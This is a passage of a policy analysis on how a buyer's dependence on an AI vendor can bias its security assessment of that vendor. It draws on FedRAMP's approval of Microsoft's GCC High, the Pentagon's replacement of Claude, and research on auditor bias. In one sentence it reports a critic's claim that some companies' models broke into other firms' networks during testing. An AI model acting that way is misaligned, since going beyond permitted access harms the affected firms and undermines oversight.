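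Impaired objectivity is the category closest to the problem of an agency that assesses a company it buys from. A consulting firm would have impaired objectivity if the Pentagon hired it to assess OpenAI's security while the firm earned a large part of its income from OpenAI. These rules are about contractors, so they don't stop the Pentagon itself from assessing OpenAI while depending on it.

Government auditors work under standards from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Independence* recognises a "structural threat" when an auditor's place in a government body could affect its objectivity, for example because it reports to the managers it is auditing. But if a department has another agency check its contractors, GAO requires the auditors to be independent of the contractors, while they need not be independent of the department.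 This suits most purchases because a buyer normally wants to catch a contractor that cheats. The rule offers less protection when the buyer would rather not find the problem, though GAO separately counts outside pressure, such as an unreasonable deadline, as a threat. These standards govern audits, not the assessments behind an ATO.

None of these rules stops an agency as a whole from judging a supplier it depends on. NIST comes closest by calling for independent assessors, but they may still work for the same agency. A general ban would be impractical because almost every agency has to evaluate what it buys.

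### A lower bar, a distorted estimate and a decision not to look

An agency that wants to approve a vendor can go wrong in different ways, and each leaves different evidence.

An agency that wants to buy from a company may lower its security standard. It may know that a capable state could probably copy the model's weights, but decide that protection against criminals is enough. This is risk acceptance, and it may be reasonable. It becomes suspect if the agency sets the standard only after learning what its preferred vendor can meet. A written standard or waiver should show when the agency made that decision.

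An agency's interest in buying from a company may distort its estimate of the company's security. Assessors may look at a poorly secured research cluster and sincerely but wrongly conclude that a foreign state would struggle to get in. To detect this, someone would have to give the same evidence to an assessor with no interest in the purchase and compare the answers.

Alternatively, the agency may not inspect the research cluster at all, in which case nobody has to lower a standard or misjudge anything. The standard reviews already leave out most research clusters, so an agency can skip one without a bad motive. To show a bad motive, an outsider would need evidence that someone proposed an inspection and that the agency turned it down to avoid what it might find.

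### The argument, premise by premise

The case against buyer-assessors runs like this:

1. An agency gains when it approves a vendor whose product it wants.
2. The agency bears only part of the loss if someone steals that vendor's weights.
3. Its judgment about the weights is discretionary and mostly secret.
4. Its verdicts therefore lean towards approval.

The Pentagon has a clear interest in approving AI vendors, because its AI office exists to speed up adoption. Competition should reduce that interest when only one vendor has a weakness, because an agency with three chatbots can reject one and still use the others. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems able to stop an attack by a capable state, so an agency that required this might have to reject most or all of the leading models, however many suppliers it had. An agency can also lose its interest in approving a vendor. The Pentagon had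 less reason to overlook Anthropic's faults after the two fell out over military use.

How much of the loss an agency bears depends on the agency. The General Services Administration would lose little if a foreign state copied a vendor's weights. The Pentagon might have to face that state's armed forces using the stolen model, so its share could be large. For the official who signs, a delay shows up within weeks and a superior will ask about it, while a theft may stay hidden until the official has retired, if it ever comes out. The premise that the buyer bears little of the loss is therefore stronger for the officials who decide than for their agencies.

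It is hard to dispute that officials have discretion, since RAND's experts disagreed deeply about what would stop a state from stealing model weights. The secrecy is only partial, because an inspector general or a congressional committee may be able to read an ATO file that the public can't. An official who expects that has a reason to be careful, but this check works only if the file includes information about the weights.

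Even if all three premises are true, they show only that an agency has a motive to be lenient and the discretion to act on it. The conclusion also depends on people's judgments shifting towards what their organisation wants, even when they are trying to be accurate. Researchers have tested this psychological claim.

### A worked sum

The agency's share of the loss matters a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the theft of a vendor's model weights would do $4 billion of harm to the country, and a security fix would cut the chance of theft by 2 percentage points. On average, the fix prevents $80 million of harm (0.02 × $4 billion). It costs the vendor $10 million and delays the product, which costs the agency $30 million. The country should want the fix because it pays $40 million for an $80 million benefit.

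An agency that looks only at its own costs and benefits sees something different.

| Agency's share of the loss | Benefit to the agency | Cost to the agency | Agency's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8 million | $30 million | Waive the fix |
| 25% | $20 million | $30 million | Waive the fix |
| 37.5% | $30 million | $30 million | Indifferent |
| 50% | $40 million | $30 million | Require the fix |
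| 100% | $80 million | $30 million | Require the fix |

The tipping point is $30 million divided by $80 million, or 37.5%. If the vendor added its own $10 million to the price, the agency would pay $40 million in all and the tipping point would rise to 50%.

The vendor also has a stake. If it bore more than an eighth of the loss, the fix would be worth more to it than the $10 million it would spend, so it might make the fix without being told to. It might still hold back if it thought it would lose the contract because of the delay.

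An agency that weighs only its own costs and benefits can also be too strict. If the fix cost the vendor $60 million and the vendor couldn't pass that on, the total cost would be $90 million and the country would be better off without the fix. An agency that bore half the loss would still demand the fix, because it would pay only $30 million for a $40 million benefit.

So far the agency has estimated the risk correctly but ignored most of the harm. If it wrote its reasoning down, a reader could see that the country was losing $40 million. Suppose instead that its assessors put the reduction in risk at 0.9 points rather than 2. The fix would then seem to prevent $36 million of harm at a cost of $40 million, and the waiver would look right for everyone. The error would be hard to spot because experts can easily differ by that much about a state's chances of getting in.

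Finally, suppose nobody knows yet whether the weakness exists. An inspection costs $1 million and has an even chance of finding it. The inspection is worth $19 million to the country, which is half of $40 million minus the cost. It has no value to the agency that bears a tenth of the loss, because the agency would waive the fix whatever the inspectors found. The agency would spend $1 million and might get only an embarrassing record of a weakness itchose not to fix.

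An agency that cares mostly about its own budget and deadlines would therefore lose least by not looking. Real agencies care about more than that, and nobody knows the true figures, so we can't use the calculation to determine how the Pentagon behaves. But it shows that an agency can reach a lenient result without being dishonest or misjudging the risk.

### Why a buyer might be strict

There is a good case for letting the buyer judge, because a customer wants a product that works and an agency that runs a compromised model will be the first harmed by it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that the executive branch has every incentive to catch a model that secretly favours its developer or a foreign power, but that officials might not look for one that secretly favours them. The commentary covers hidden objectives in a model's behaviour, not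 stolen weights.

The buyer may also know more. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, acknowledge the argument that people with a stake in a decision often have the most relevant expertise, although they think many conflicts of interest do serious damage anyway. The Pentagon's National Security Agency is an obvious example of a buyer with that expertise.

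The buyer can also make demands of the vendor. Mitch and colleagues describe a scheme in which the government authorizes AI developers for federal use and can suspend or revoke the authorization if their security gets worse. An outside assessor with no contract can give a vendor a poor grade but can't stop its payments.

These points about tampering are strong, and they partly apply to theft, because many of the same measures protect against both. An agency that insists on tight access controls to prevent changes to a model also makes the model harder to copy. But some defences mainly stop theft. Hardware that limits how fast data can leave a building, one of RAND's SL4 measures, does little to prevent someone from adding a few poisoned documents to the training data. An agency that thinks only of its own service has little reason to pay for such hardware, or to worry about a newer model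 that it hasn't bought.

The government's leverage as a buyer also has limits. Mitch and colleagues rate the security that federal authorization would achieve as medium, because companies could avoid the scheme by not selling to the government. They give a high rating to standards that the law imposes on all high-risk developers. A vendor also may not fear losing a contract on which the Pentagon has spent little.

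The US Supreme Court considered a similar defence in Metropolitan Life Insurance Company v. Glenn (2008). MetLife both decided whether workers at the retailer Sears qualified for disability benefits and paid those benefits. It argued that an insurer has good reason to judge claims accurately, since customers and regulators may punish one that doesn't. The court accepted that this made insurers different from employers, but held that the dual role was still a conflict. One reason was that an employer buys insurance for other people, so it may care more about low rates than about accurate decisions. An agency is in much the same position with weight security, because most of the benefit goes to people outside it.

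The court did not forbid the dual role, but told judges to treat the conflict as one factor among several, which could decide a case when the others were closely balanced. The conflict should count for more if an insurer had a history of biased decisions, and for less, "perhaps to the vanishing point", if the insurer had separated its claims staff from people with an interest in the firm's finances or penalised inaccurate decisions regardless of who benefited.

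The court also considered MetLife's inconsistency. MetLife had encouraged the claimant, Wanda Glenn, to tell the Social Security Administration that she could do no work, and received three-quarters of her backdated payment. It then decided that she could work, which saved it money again. The ruling concerns employee benefits and doesn't bind the Pentagon, but an outsider could similarly check whether an agency has taken inconsistent positions that both suited it.

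### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence that incentives change what assessors report comes from Gujarat, India, where heavily polluting factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, conducted with the state regulator, involving 473 factories.

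Researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a new auditing system. They chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate high enough to cover the work. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just under it. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking the measurements at all. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the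 dirtiest plants cut theirs the most.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firms reported more honestly under the new one. So the result does not seem to come from better firms joining the new system. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they could not tell from the experiment which one had the most effect, although other evidence suggested that paying for accuracy helped.

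In Gujarat, the plant paid its auditor, whereas the Pentagon pays the vendor it assesses, and the vendor can't replace the Pentagon's assessors with more lenient ones. An engineer can also measure the smoke from a chimney again, but there is no equally clear way to measure whether a state could steal a set of weights. FedRAMP is closer to the Gujarat case because the vendor hires its own assessor, although FedRAMP's staff review the results.

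### Experiments on assessors' judgment

The Gujarat auditors may have known that their readings were false. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) examined whether an interest can also change what assessors sincerely believe. The study gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms. Half were asked to imagine that the company in each case had hired them, and the other half that they were working for a potential investor in it. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second group 21%.

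That is a modest gap, but the cases were hypothetical and nobody's income depended on the answers. The auditors also had reason to watch for bias in their own answers. They had all recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction, and the consent form's title included the words "Auditor independence and bias".

In a second experiment, the researchers assigned 112 members of the public to be buyers, sellers or their advisers in the sale of a company. After advising their side, the advisers privately estimated what the company was worth, with a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's estimate, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. Different kinds of pay, including a fixed fee, made no significant difference to these private estimates.

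The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. If people can't tell how much their role has influenced their judgment, an official's sincere assurance of objectivity is weak evidence.

*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* describes a similar effect in trained professionals. Researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders, and led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, with differences of up to 0.85 standard deviations.

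Moore and colleagues had earlier called this kind of process "moral seduction". They argued that most professionals do not notice the gradual pressures on their judgment and sincerely believe outsiders' concerns are overblown. Their article proposes a theory and does not measure how often moral seduction happens, but the experiments fit the theory fairly well.

These findings apply more directly to a buyer-assessor than the Gujarat trial does, because they show a bias that arises without payment from the company under review. That bias can also make an assessor stricter. In the accounting experiment, the investor is the closest match for a purchasing agency, and the auditors who worked for the investor were the stricter group. Buyers' advisers undervalued the company because their side wanted a low price. A buyer who is haggling, or who will bear the whole loss from a bad purchase, has reason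 to look for faults. An agency has less reason to look for them if it is in a hurry and the theft of what it is buying would mostly hurt others.

### Agencies with two jobs

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US government broke up the Minerals Management Service, which had promoted offshore drilling, collected money from it and regulated its safety. Many people blamed lax regulation on this combination of jobs. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) tested that view on 144 federal agencies, using the White House budget office's scores from 2002 to 2008 for how well the agencies' programmes achieved their goals.

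The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 47.9 out of 100, compared with 56.9 for the other 106. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan allowed for the agencies' funding and political leanings, and it was the same size when he compared agencies within the same departments.

In the mixed agencies, regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and non-regulatory ones 48.2. If the other work had crowded out regulation, the regulatory programmes should have done worse than the rest. Combining the jobs seems to go with poorer results in both, which looks more like confusion about priorities than like one job taking priority over the other.

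*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance (2018)* attributes much of the problem to agencies having to take conflicting stances towards the same people or companies. The Pentagon is in that position whenever it needs a vendor's help to meet a deadline and also has to inspect the vendor's security.

Carrigan still doubts that splitting agencies is always the answer. Two jobs may have conflicting aims and still depend on close cooperation. An assessor who works with the people deploying a model, for example, may learn sooner that someone has made an extra copy of its weights. Barriers between the two groups can reduce the conflict, but they also make it harder to share information. An agency may also favour one of its jobs when politicians and the public want it to, and a separate regulator would face the same pressure. Outside events can make either the conflict or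 the need for cooperation more important. In a later book, Carrigan again concluded that combining competing missions is sometimes better than separating them.

His data are only distantly related to weight security. Two-thirds of the agencies he studied did not regulate, and he counted an agency as mixed if it combined regulation with any other kind of work. A buyer-assessor has a more specific conflict, because it needs a product from the company it judges. The scores also measure whether programmes reached their goals, which provides little evidence about whether regulators were too lenient. A programme whose goal was to put a chatbot on every desk by a certain date could score well even if the vendor's weights were easy to steal.

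## How dependence on a vendor can change a verdict

Agencies rarely publish their reasons for approving a product, so outsiders can seldom show that an agency's need for it changed a security verdict. The best-documented exception is FedRAMP's authorization of Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a set of cloud services for sensitive government information that includes email and Teams. In 2026 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, reconstructed that decision from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. The dispute was about how well Microsoft protected its customers' data, not about model weights.

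### The review of GCC High

The Justice Department was the first to review Microsoft's GCC High. FedRAMP had a long backlog, so many agencies reviewed products against its standards themselves and sent it the results afterwards. The department let only US citizens work on its systems unless it granted a waiver, so some Justice officials worried about who could reach court and law enforcement records in the cloud. Its specialists thought GCC High could meet the citizenship requirement. An assessor hired by Microsoft examined the service, and the department did its own evaluation. In early 2020 Melinda Rogers, then the deputy chief information officer, approved GCC High and soon deployed it across the department.

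Her decision also put GCC High on FedRAMP's public marketplace as a product "in process", which was good advertising. Other agencies could start using it before FedRAMP had finished, or even begun, its review.

FedRAMP's own review started in April 2020. The Government Accountability Office had recently found that some agencies' reviews were poor, and FedRAMP had begun to look harder at what agencies sent it. Its reviewers wanted data flow diagrams, which show how data moves between servers and where the servers encrypt it. Without them, a reviewer can't tell whether someone who intercepted the data could read it. Microsoft said drawing one for every service was too difficult, so the reviewers asked for a diagram of only the Exchange Online email service. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where its servers encrypted and decrypted the data.

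Members of the FedRAMP team told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. The team gave Microsoft a template but still found its diagrams too vague. "We never got past Exchange," one former reviewer said. John Bergin, who became Microsoft's main contact with the government, blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for the diagrams to meet. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and found other ways to share what the reviewers wanted. The trouble may have been partly technical, because Microsoft's own engineers had struggled to map services built on decades-old code.

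Microsoft paid two outside firms, Coalfire and then Kratos, to assess GCC High. FedRAMP encouraged such firms to tell it in confidence what they would not put in a report about a paying client. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both firms said in 2020 that they could not get enough information from Microsoft to assess the service properly. Kratos says it would never approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and that Microsoft submitted every diagram FedRAMP required. Coalfire declined to comment, and Microsoft says it knew of no private warnings. The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, said that assessors should record such problems as formal findings, and that the system creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who behave professionally.

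In the summer of 2023, Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, a cheaper version of the same cloud, and stole emails from senior officials. FedRAMP had already authorized GCC, and the White House asked for a briefing. Afterward, Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, thought that the White House would support him if he stood firm, and that his office would be blamed if hackers got into anything it had authorized. That October he told Microsoft that the review was over and that the company would have to start again if it wanted an authorization. His staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft, but they still did not have the diagrams.

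Bergin then urged the Justice Department to "throw around our weight", according to an official there. Two people who attended a meeting in December 2023 told ProPublica that Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, sat beside Bergin and criticised FedRAMP's work. Bergin argued that FedRAMP should simply accept the findings of the department and the outside assessor.

Meanwhile, more agencies had adopted GCC High. Defence contractors had too, because the Pentagon requires them to use cloud products that meet FedRAMP's standards, and Microsoft marketed GCC High as meeting them. As the review dragged on, some contractors worried that they were breaking the rules, and Pentagon officials phoned FedRAMP to ask about the delay.

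Pete Waterman, who became FedRAMP's permanent director in the summer of 2024, restarted the review with a new team, which set aside the argument about diagrams and looked at other evidence. The team reviewed only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, but found basic problems with how Microsoft scanned for weaknesses and how quickly it fixed them. In its written summary, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

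The same document said FedRAMP should approve the service anyway because a refusal would affect several agencies that already relied on it. The team thought it "better value" to authorize GCC High and attach conditions. FedRAMP did so on 26 December 2024, nearly five years after its review began. It added a cover report that listed the deficiencies and warned other agencies of unknown risks.

Microsoft says that FedRAMP never gave it the team's findings and that the company has since met the conditions. When ProPublica read the findings to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning". GSA did not answer questions about GCC High, but said that FedRAMP had become stricter about oversight since 2020. It added that the programme's role is to give agencies enough information to judge the risk, and "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". A 2024 White House memo had called for a programme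 that could also analyse and validate cloud companies' security claims.

The conditions work only if someone checks that they are met. FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, and its director has said the staff focus entirely on issuing authorizations.

### Why use before the verdict matters

Much of this account comes from unnamed reviewers who lost the argument and may remember it in their own favour. The written summary is better evidence because it records both the low opinion of GCC High and the reason for approving it, something few agencies do so explicitly.

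Two teams of reviewers, a year apart, looked at different material and reached much the same conclusion about the service's security, but the first ended the review and the second recommended approval. The final decision looks more like risk acceptance than a distorted estimate, because FedRAMP did not persuade itself that the service was secure. Unusually, though, the officials did not know how large a risk they were accepting. "We can't even quantify the unknowns," one reviewer had told the Justice Department.

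The number of agencies already using a service can reverse the verdict on it, even when the security evidence stays the same. Suppose ten agencies want a cloud service. For each of them, it is worth $5 million more than the next best product, but its weak security will cause $12 million of harm on average. An agency that adopts it therefore loses $7 million. An agency that already has it would have to spend $20 million to leave, so staying is $13 million cheaper. If k agencies already use the service when the assessor decides, refusing it saves the other 10 − k agencies $7 million each but leaves each current user $13 million worse off. The government's net gain from refusal, in millions of dollars, is 7 × (10 − k) − 13 × k, or 70 − 20k, which is positive if three or fewer agencies already use the service and negative if four or more do.

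| Agencies already using the service | Gain or loss to the government from refusing it |
|---|---|
| 0 | $70 million gain |
| 3 | $10 million gain |
| 4 | $10 million loss |
| 10 | $130 million loss |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on a biased assessor. An unbiased one should refuse the service until the fourth agency signs up and approve it after that. The mistake is letting agencies adopt the service before the check is finished. FedRAMP's December 2024 decision may therefore have been sensible by the time it was made, even if a refusal in 2020 would have been better.

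An assessor can sometimes let agencies that already use a service keep it and bar the rest. With four agencies already using the service, barring the other six would save $42 million compared with letting everyone in. FedRAMP's cover report was a weaker version of this, because it warned agencies that had not yet adopted GCC High but left the choice to them. The service's official approval also worked against the warning.

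If customers can sign up during a review, a vendor that expects to do badly has a reason to answer reviewers slowly. This doesn't prove that Microsoft stalled. It wanted the authorization, and Bergin complained to the Justice Department that the delay was keeping GCC High from selling freely. But whatever the reason for the delay, each new customer made the reviewers' threat to refuse authorization less believable.

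Agencies' reliance on GCC High can't fully explain FedRAMP's decisions. Agencies already relied on the service in October 2023, when Conrad ended the review. He had White House support and could point to a recent Chinese break-in. A different director was in charge when FedRAMP approved the service, and FedRAMP might have withheld approval longer under the same leadership. Still, the growing number of customers gave Microsoft's side an argument that did not depend on the quality of the evidence.

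The Justice Department's role is harder to judge. The department approved GCC High before depending on it, so dependence can't explain the original decision. But by 2023, it would have been expensive and difficult for the department to stop using the product. Rogers had won praise for modernising the department's technology, and without FedRAMP's approval she would have been the official to blame for a serious breach. Eric Mill, then GSA's executive director for cloud strategy, told ProPublica that the staff and contractors involved thought the department was too sympathetic to Microsoft's claims. Microsoft says that Rogers considered FedRAMP's approach misguided and thought it had improperly dismissed her staff's extensive evaluations. Both accounts could be true, since people who spend months evaluating a product may sincerely trust their work more than they should.

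Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025. The company says there was "absolutely no connection" between the hiring and her decisions on GCC High, and nothing in ProPublica's account shows one. An agency that runs a whole department on a product would have reason to defend it even if nobody there wanted a job with the vendor.

### What carries over to model weights

GCC High provides no evidence about how well any company guards its model weights, because the reviewers were checking how Microsoft handled government data.

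Dropping a chatbot that a million people rely on is equally disruptive whether the problem is leaked data or exposed model weights, because the disruption comes from losing the product. The pressure to approve may be stronger when weights are at risk. The Justice Department argued for approving GCC High even though its own court records were at stake, whereas an agency whose vendor loses its weights may not notice any harm to itself.

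An agency may not have to give up a product to act on a bad security finding. If foreign spies can reach a vendor's research cluster, for example, the agency can keep using the chatbot while the vendor fixes the cluster. A flaw that lets hackers read the agency's email is different, because it puts staff at risk every day they use the service. Acting on a finding about the cluster could therefore disrupt the agency much less than refusing GCC High would have. If the vendor refuses to fix the problem, though, the agency has to fall back on threatening to leave, and the vendor can judge from the agency's dependence whether the threat is serious.

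Delay is also more dangerous with model weights than with cloud data. An agency that leaves an insecure cloud service at least stops putting new data into it, but changing vendors can't undo the theft of a model. A verdict that takes five years would be of little use if the weights were stolen in the second year.

As an equivalent of the FedRAMP reviewers' main request, an assessor could ask an AI developer for a map showing where every copy of its weights is, how it gets there, and which people and programs can load it. None of the four standard reviews includes a request for such a map of the whole company, so no official is waiting for a document that never comes, as FedRAMP's reviewers were. If dependence affects how the Pentagon treats weight security, it may do so much earlier, when officials decide whether to ask at all, and that decision would leave no damning summary for reporters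 to find.

A buyer may also know little about who has access to a vendor's systems, as GCC High shows. In 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft used engineers based in China to maintain government cloud systems, including GCC High. A Justice Department employee said officials there learned about it from the news, although the department had chosen the service partly to keep foreigners away from its systems. Microsoft acknowledged that its written security plan for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers, but said it had told Justice officials before 2020. It has since stopped using engineers based in China on government systems. One of the main ways a model's weights could leak is through people with legitimate access, and an agency that doesn't know who maintains its own email service is unlikely to know who can copy a vendor's models.

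### How hard it was to leave Claude

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026 shows roughly how much a military can come to depend on one AI model. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, was the first the Pentagon brought into its classified networks. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reports that it was still the only one available there in mid-February 2026. Neither article gives the date Claude was introduced. Counting from Anthropic's award in July 2025, it was the only model there for about seven months, but the true period could be longer or shorter.

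One official told Axios that it would be difficult to replace Anthropic's Claude quickly because the other companies "are just behind" in specialised government uses. Another, quoted in the Axios article on the threatened punishment, expected disentangling it to be "an enormous pain". After a dispute over limits on military use, President Trump ordered most agencies to stop using Anthropic's products at once. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reported that he gave the Pentagon six months because the technology was already embedded in military platforms.

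Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report from March, says some staff who had used Claude to search large sets of data went back to doing this by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Developers lost Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the automated agents they had built to sift information. Palantir, a data company, had used Claude Code to build parts of its Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting. One person familiar with the matter said Palantir would have to switch models and rebuild some of the software.

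Any replacement also needed a new security approval. Joe Saunders, the chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff delayed the switch. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope that the government and Anthropic would settle their dispute before the deadline.

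The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic also extended beyond Anthropic's own contract. The Pentagon ordered its contractors to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic's products, which suggests that it did not already know. An assessor who looked only at the contract's $200 million ceiling, or at what the Pentagon had paid Anthropic, would have missed the systems in which other companies had installed Claude.

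On 10 September, six months after the defence secretary's order in early March, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that all of the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

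Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on 11 October that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Michael and Sankar both had reasons to make the change sound easy. Michael was defending his department's decision, and Sankar told the same interviewer that customers' ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. Two weeks later, Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, doubted that the military had stopped relying on Claude. However, the reports they link to about its struggle to remove Claude date from March, so they do not contradict what Michael and Sankar said in the autumn. The Pentagon probably finished replacing Claude, or came close, within about seven months.

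That is faster than Saunders predicted. He may have overestimated the work, since replacing the model inside an approved system may need less checking than replacing the whole system. Or the Pentagon may have hurried the approvals, which would be more worrying because a buyer that urgently needs to leave one vendor has a strong reason to assess the next one leniently. The public accounts do not include how long the assessors spent on each replacement.

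It is also hard to tell how much the military lost in the process. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. Another official told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes at home, with a private Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems. But that official mainly blamed the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the models to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

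The Pentagon's departure from Claude suggests how disruptive it would have been, in early 2026, to act on a finding that the model's weights were poorly secured, although that was not why it left. A security assessor who concluded that a foreign state could steal Claude would have been asking commanders to give up the only model on their classified networks, spend months rebuilding, and switch to rivals that officials considered inferior. The assessor would have had to persuade the defence secretary, who could order the change on his own authority.

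The case also weakens the claim that dependence determines verdicts. The Pentagon's leaders judged Anthropic harshly and chose to leave when the Pentagon relied on it most, accepting the disruption. Dependence did delay the consequences in this case. Air Force Times reported in March that the military was still using Claude in the war with Iran after formally designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

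### More suppliers and replaceable parts

The Pentagon has since tried to avoid relying on one company again. Michael said relying on a single model was a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because any model may fall behind its competitors. The May 2026 agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks brought in more suppliers. Sankar said people who build AI applications for the department now choose among models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and others.

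This should lower the cost of a strict verdict. In the example of the ten agencies, leaving cost each agency $20 million. If it cost only $2 million, every agency would lose less by leaving than the $7 million it would lose by staying, so refusal would be right no matter how many had already signed up. An assessor could take five years and still be free to refuse, although the users would be exposed in the meantime.

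How easily an agency can switch models depends on how engineers build the systems around them. US law has for years required major weapons programmes to use modular designs where practicable, so that the military can replace one part without rebuilding the rest. A language model is harder to replace than its text input and output suggest, because people write prompts and workflows to suit a particular model. Some of Maven's needed rebuilding when it stopped using Claude. A contract can require a standard connection between the model and the platform, but the Pentagon can only confirm that the parts are replaceable by sometimes replacing them.

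Switching vendors achieves little if none of them can stop a capable state from stealing model weights. Open-weight models may avoid this problem, because anyone can already download their weights. Sankar named Nvidia's Nemotron as one that the Pentagon uses. If such a model were good enough for an agency's work, the agency would have an alternative to every vendor that keeps its weights secret.

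Dependence may also move to another company. Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir owns the Maven platform and licenses it to the military. The platform holds the data and tools that the models work with. The Pentagon can now change the model inside Maven fairly quickly, but Maven itself would be much harder to replace. If model weights were ever stored on equipment that such a company ran, an assessor would have to judge that company's security too, and the Pentagon would be less free to reject the company than to reject any single model.

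### Relying on vendors to explain the risks

A buyer can also depend on a vendor for knowledge. FedRAMP's reviewers needed Microsoft to explain how its cloud worked, and when the explanations were inadequate, they had no other way to examine it. The Pentagon built some of this reliance into the 2025 agreements, in which all four vendors promised to advise it on its AI strategy and to forecast the risks of future models, including their own.

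According to the contract papers that The Intercept obtained, Google was to brief officials on how America's adversaries use AI and lead seminars on using it responsibly. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. OpenAI's February 2026 amendment, which covers classified networks, allows the company to place engineers with military commands to help staff install and use its system. The person best able to answer an officer's questions about the model's risks may therefore be an OpenAI employee.

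The contracts give a reason to listen to the companies. They describe the companies as having "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of what is coming next, which can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". This is a good argument, because the companies train models long before anyone outside can test them and are often the only people who know what the next one can do. They also know where they keep their weights and which attacks they have already detected. An agency that refused to listen to them because they were biased would know less, and might judge their security less accurately.

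Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute considers such self-reporting a conflict of interest. She told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts have so far offered little evidence and have emphasised dangers that suit them, such as an AI arms race or a speculative threat to human existence. She also questioned whether companies whose models had recently broken into other firms' networks during testing were fit to help design safeguards. She wants the government to rely on independent assessments.

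Khlaaf is right that the companies can choose which dangers to emphasise, and this could easily distort how the Pentagon thinks about theft. A vendor gains from warning that China wants to steal American models, because this makes its product sound valuable and may bring government help. It gains much less from explaining how a spy might get into its own research cluster. Officials could receive accurate briefings on foreign espionage for years and learn almost nothing about the security of the companies that brief them.

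Independent assessors would not remove the dependence entirely, because they would need the same access and explanations from the companies. But they could have more reason to keep asking when an answer is incomplete. Having several vendors also helps, because an agency can compare them. FedRAMP's staff could tell that Microsoft's diagrams lacked detail because Amazon and Google had drawn better ones. The Pentagon could likewise ask each of its vendors the same questions about model weights and compare the answers, though it would need its own staff who know enough to notice what is missing.

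A company's forecasts of what its models will be able to do could be useful evidence. If it tells the Pentagon to expect a far more capable model next year, that implies it will soon have a far more valuable set of weights to protect. An official could ask how the company will protect them and put the answer on file before anyone in the department starts using the model.

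## Deployment deadlines and the approval of Grok

Officials now have little time to get that answer before deployment. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed an AI strategy memo that sets a deadline for deploying new models and lists security approvals among the obstacles to remove. Six weeks later the Pentagon agreed to use Grok, xAI's model, on its classified networks, although staff in several parts of the government had raised concerns about it. The memo gives officials reasons to approve vendors quickly, and the Grok agreement is the closest thing to a test of whether they do so too readily.

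### What the January 2026 memo rewards

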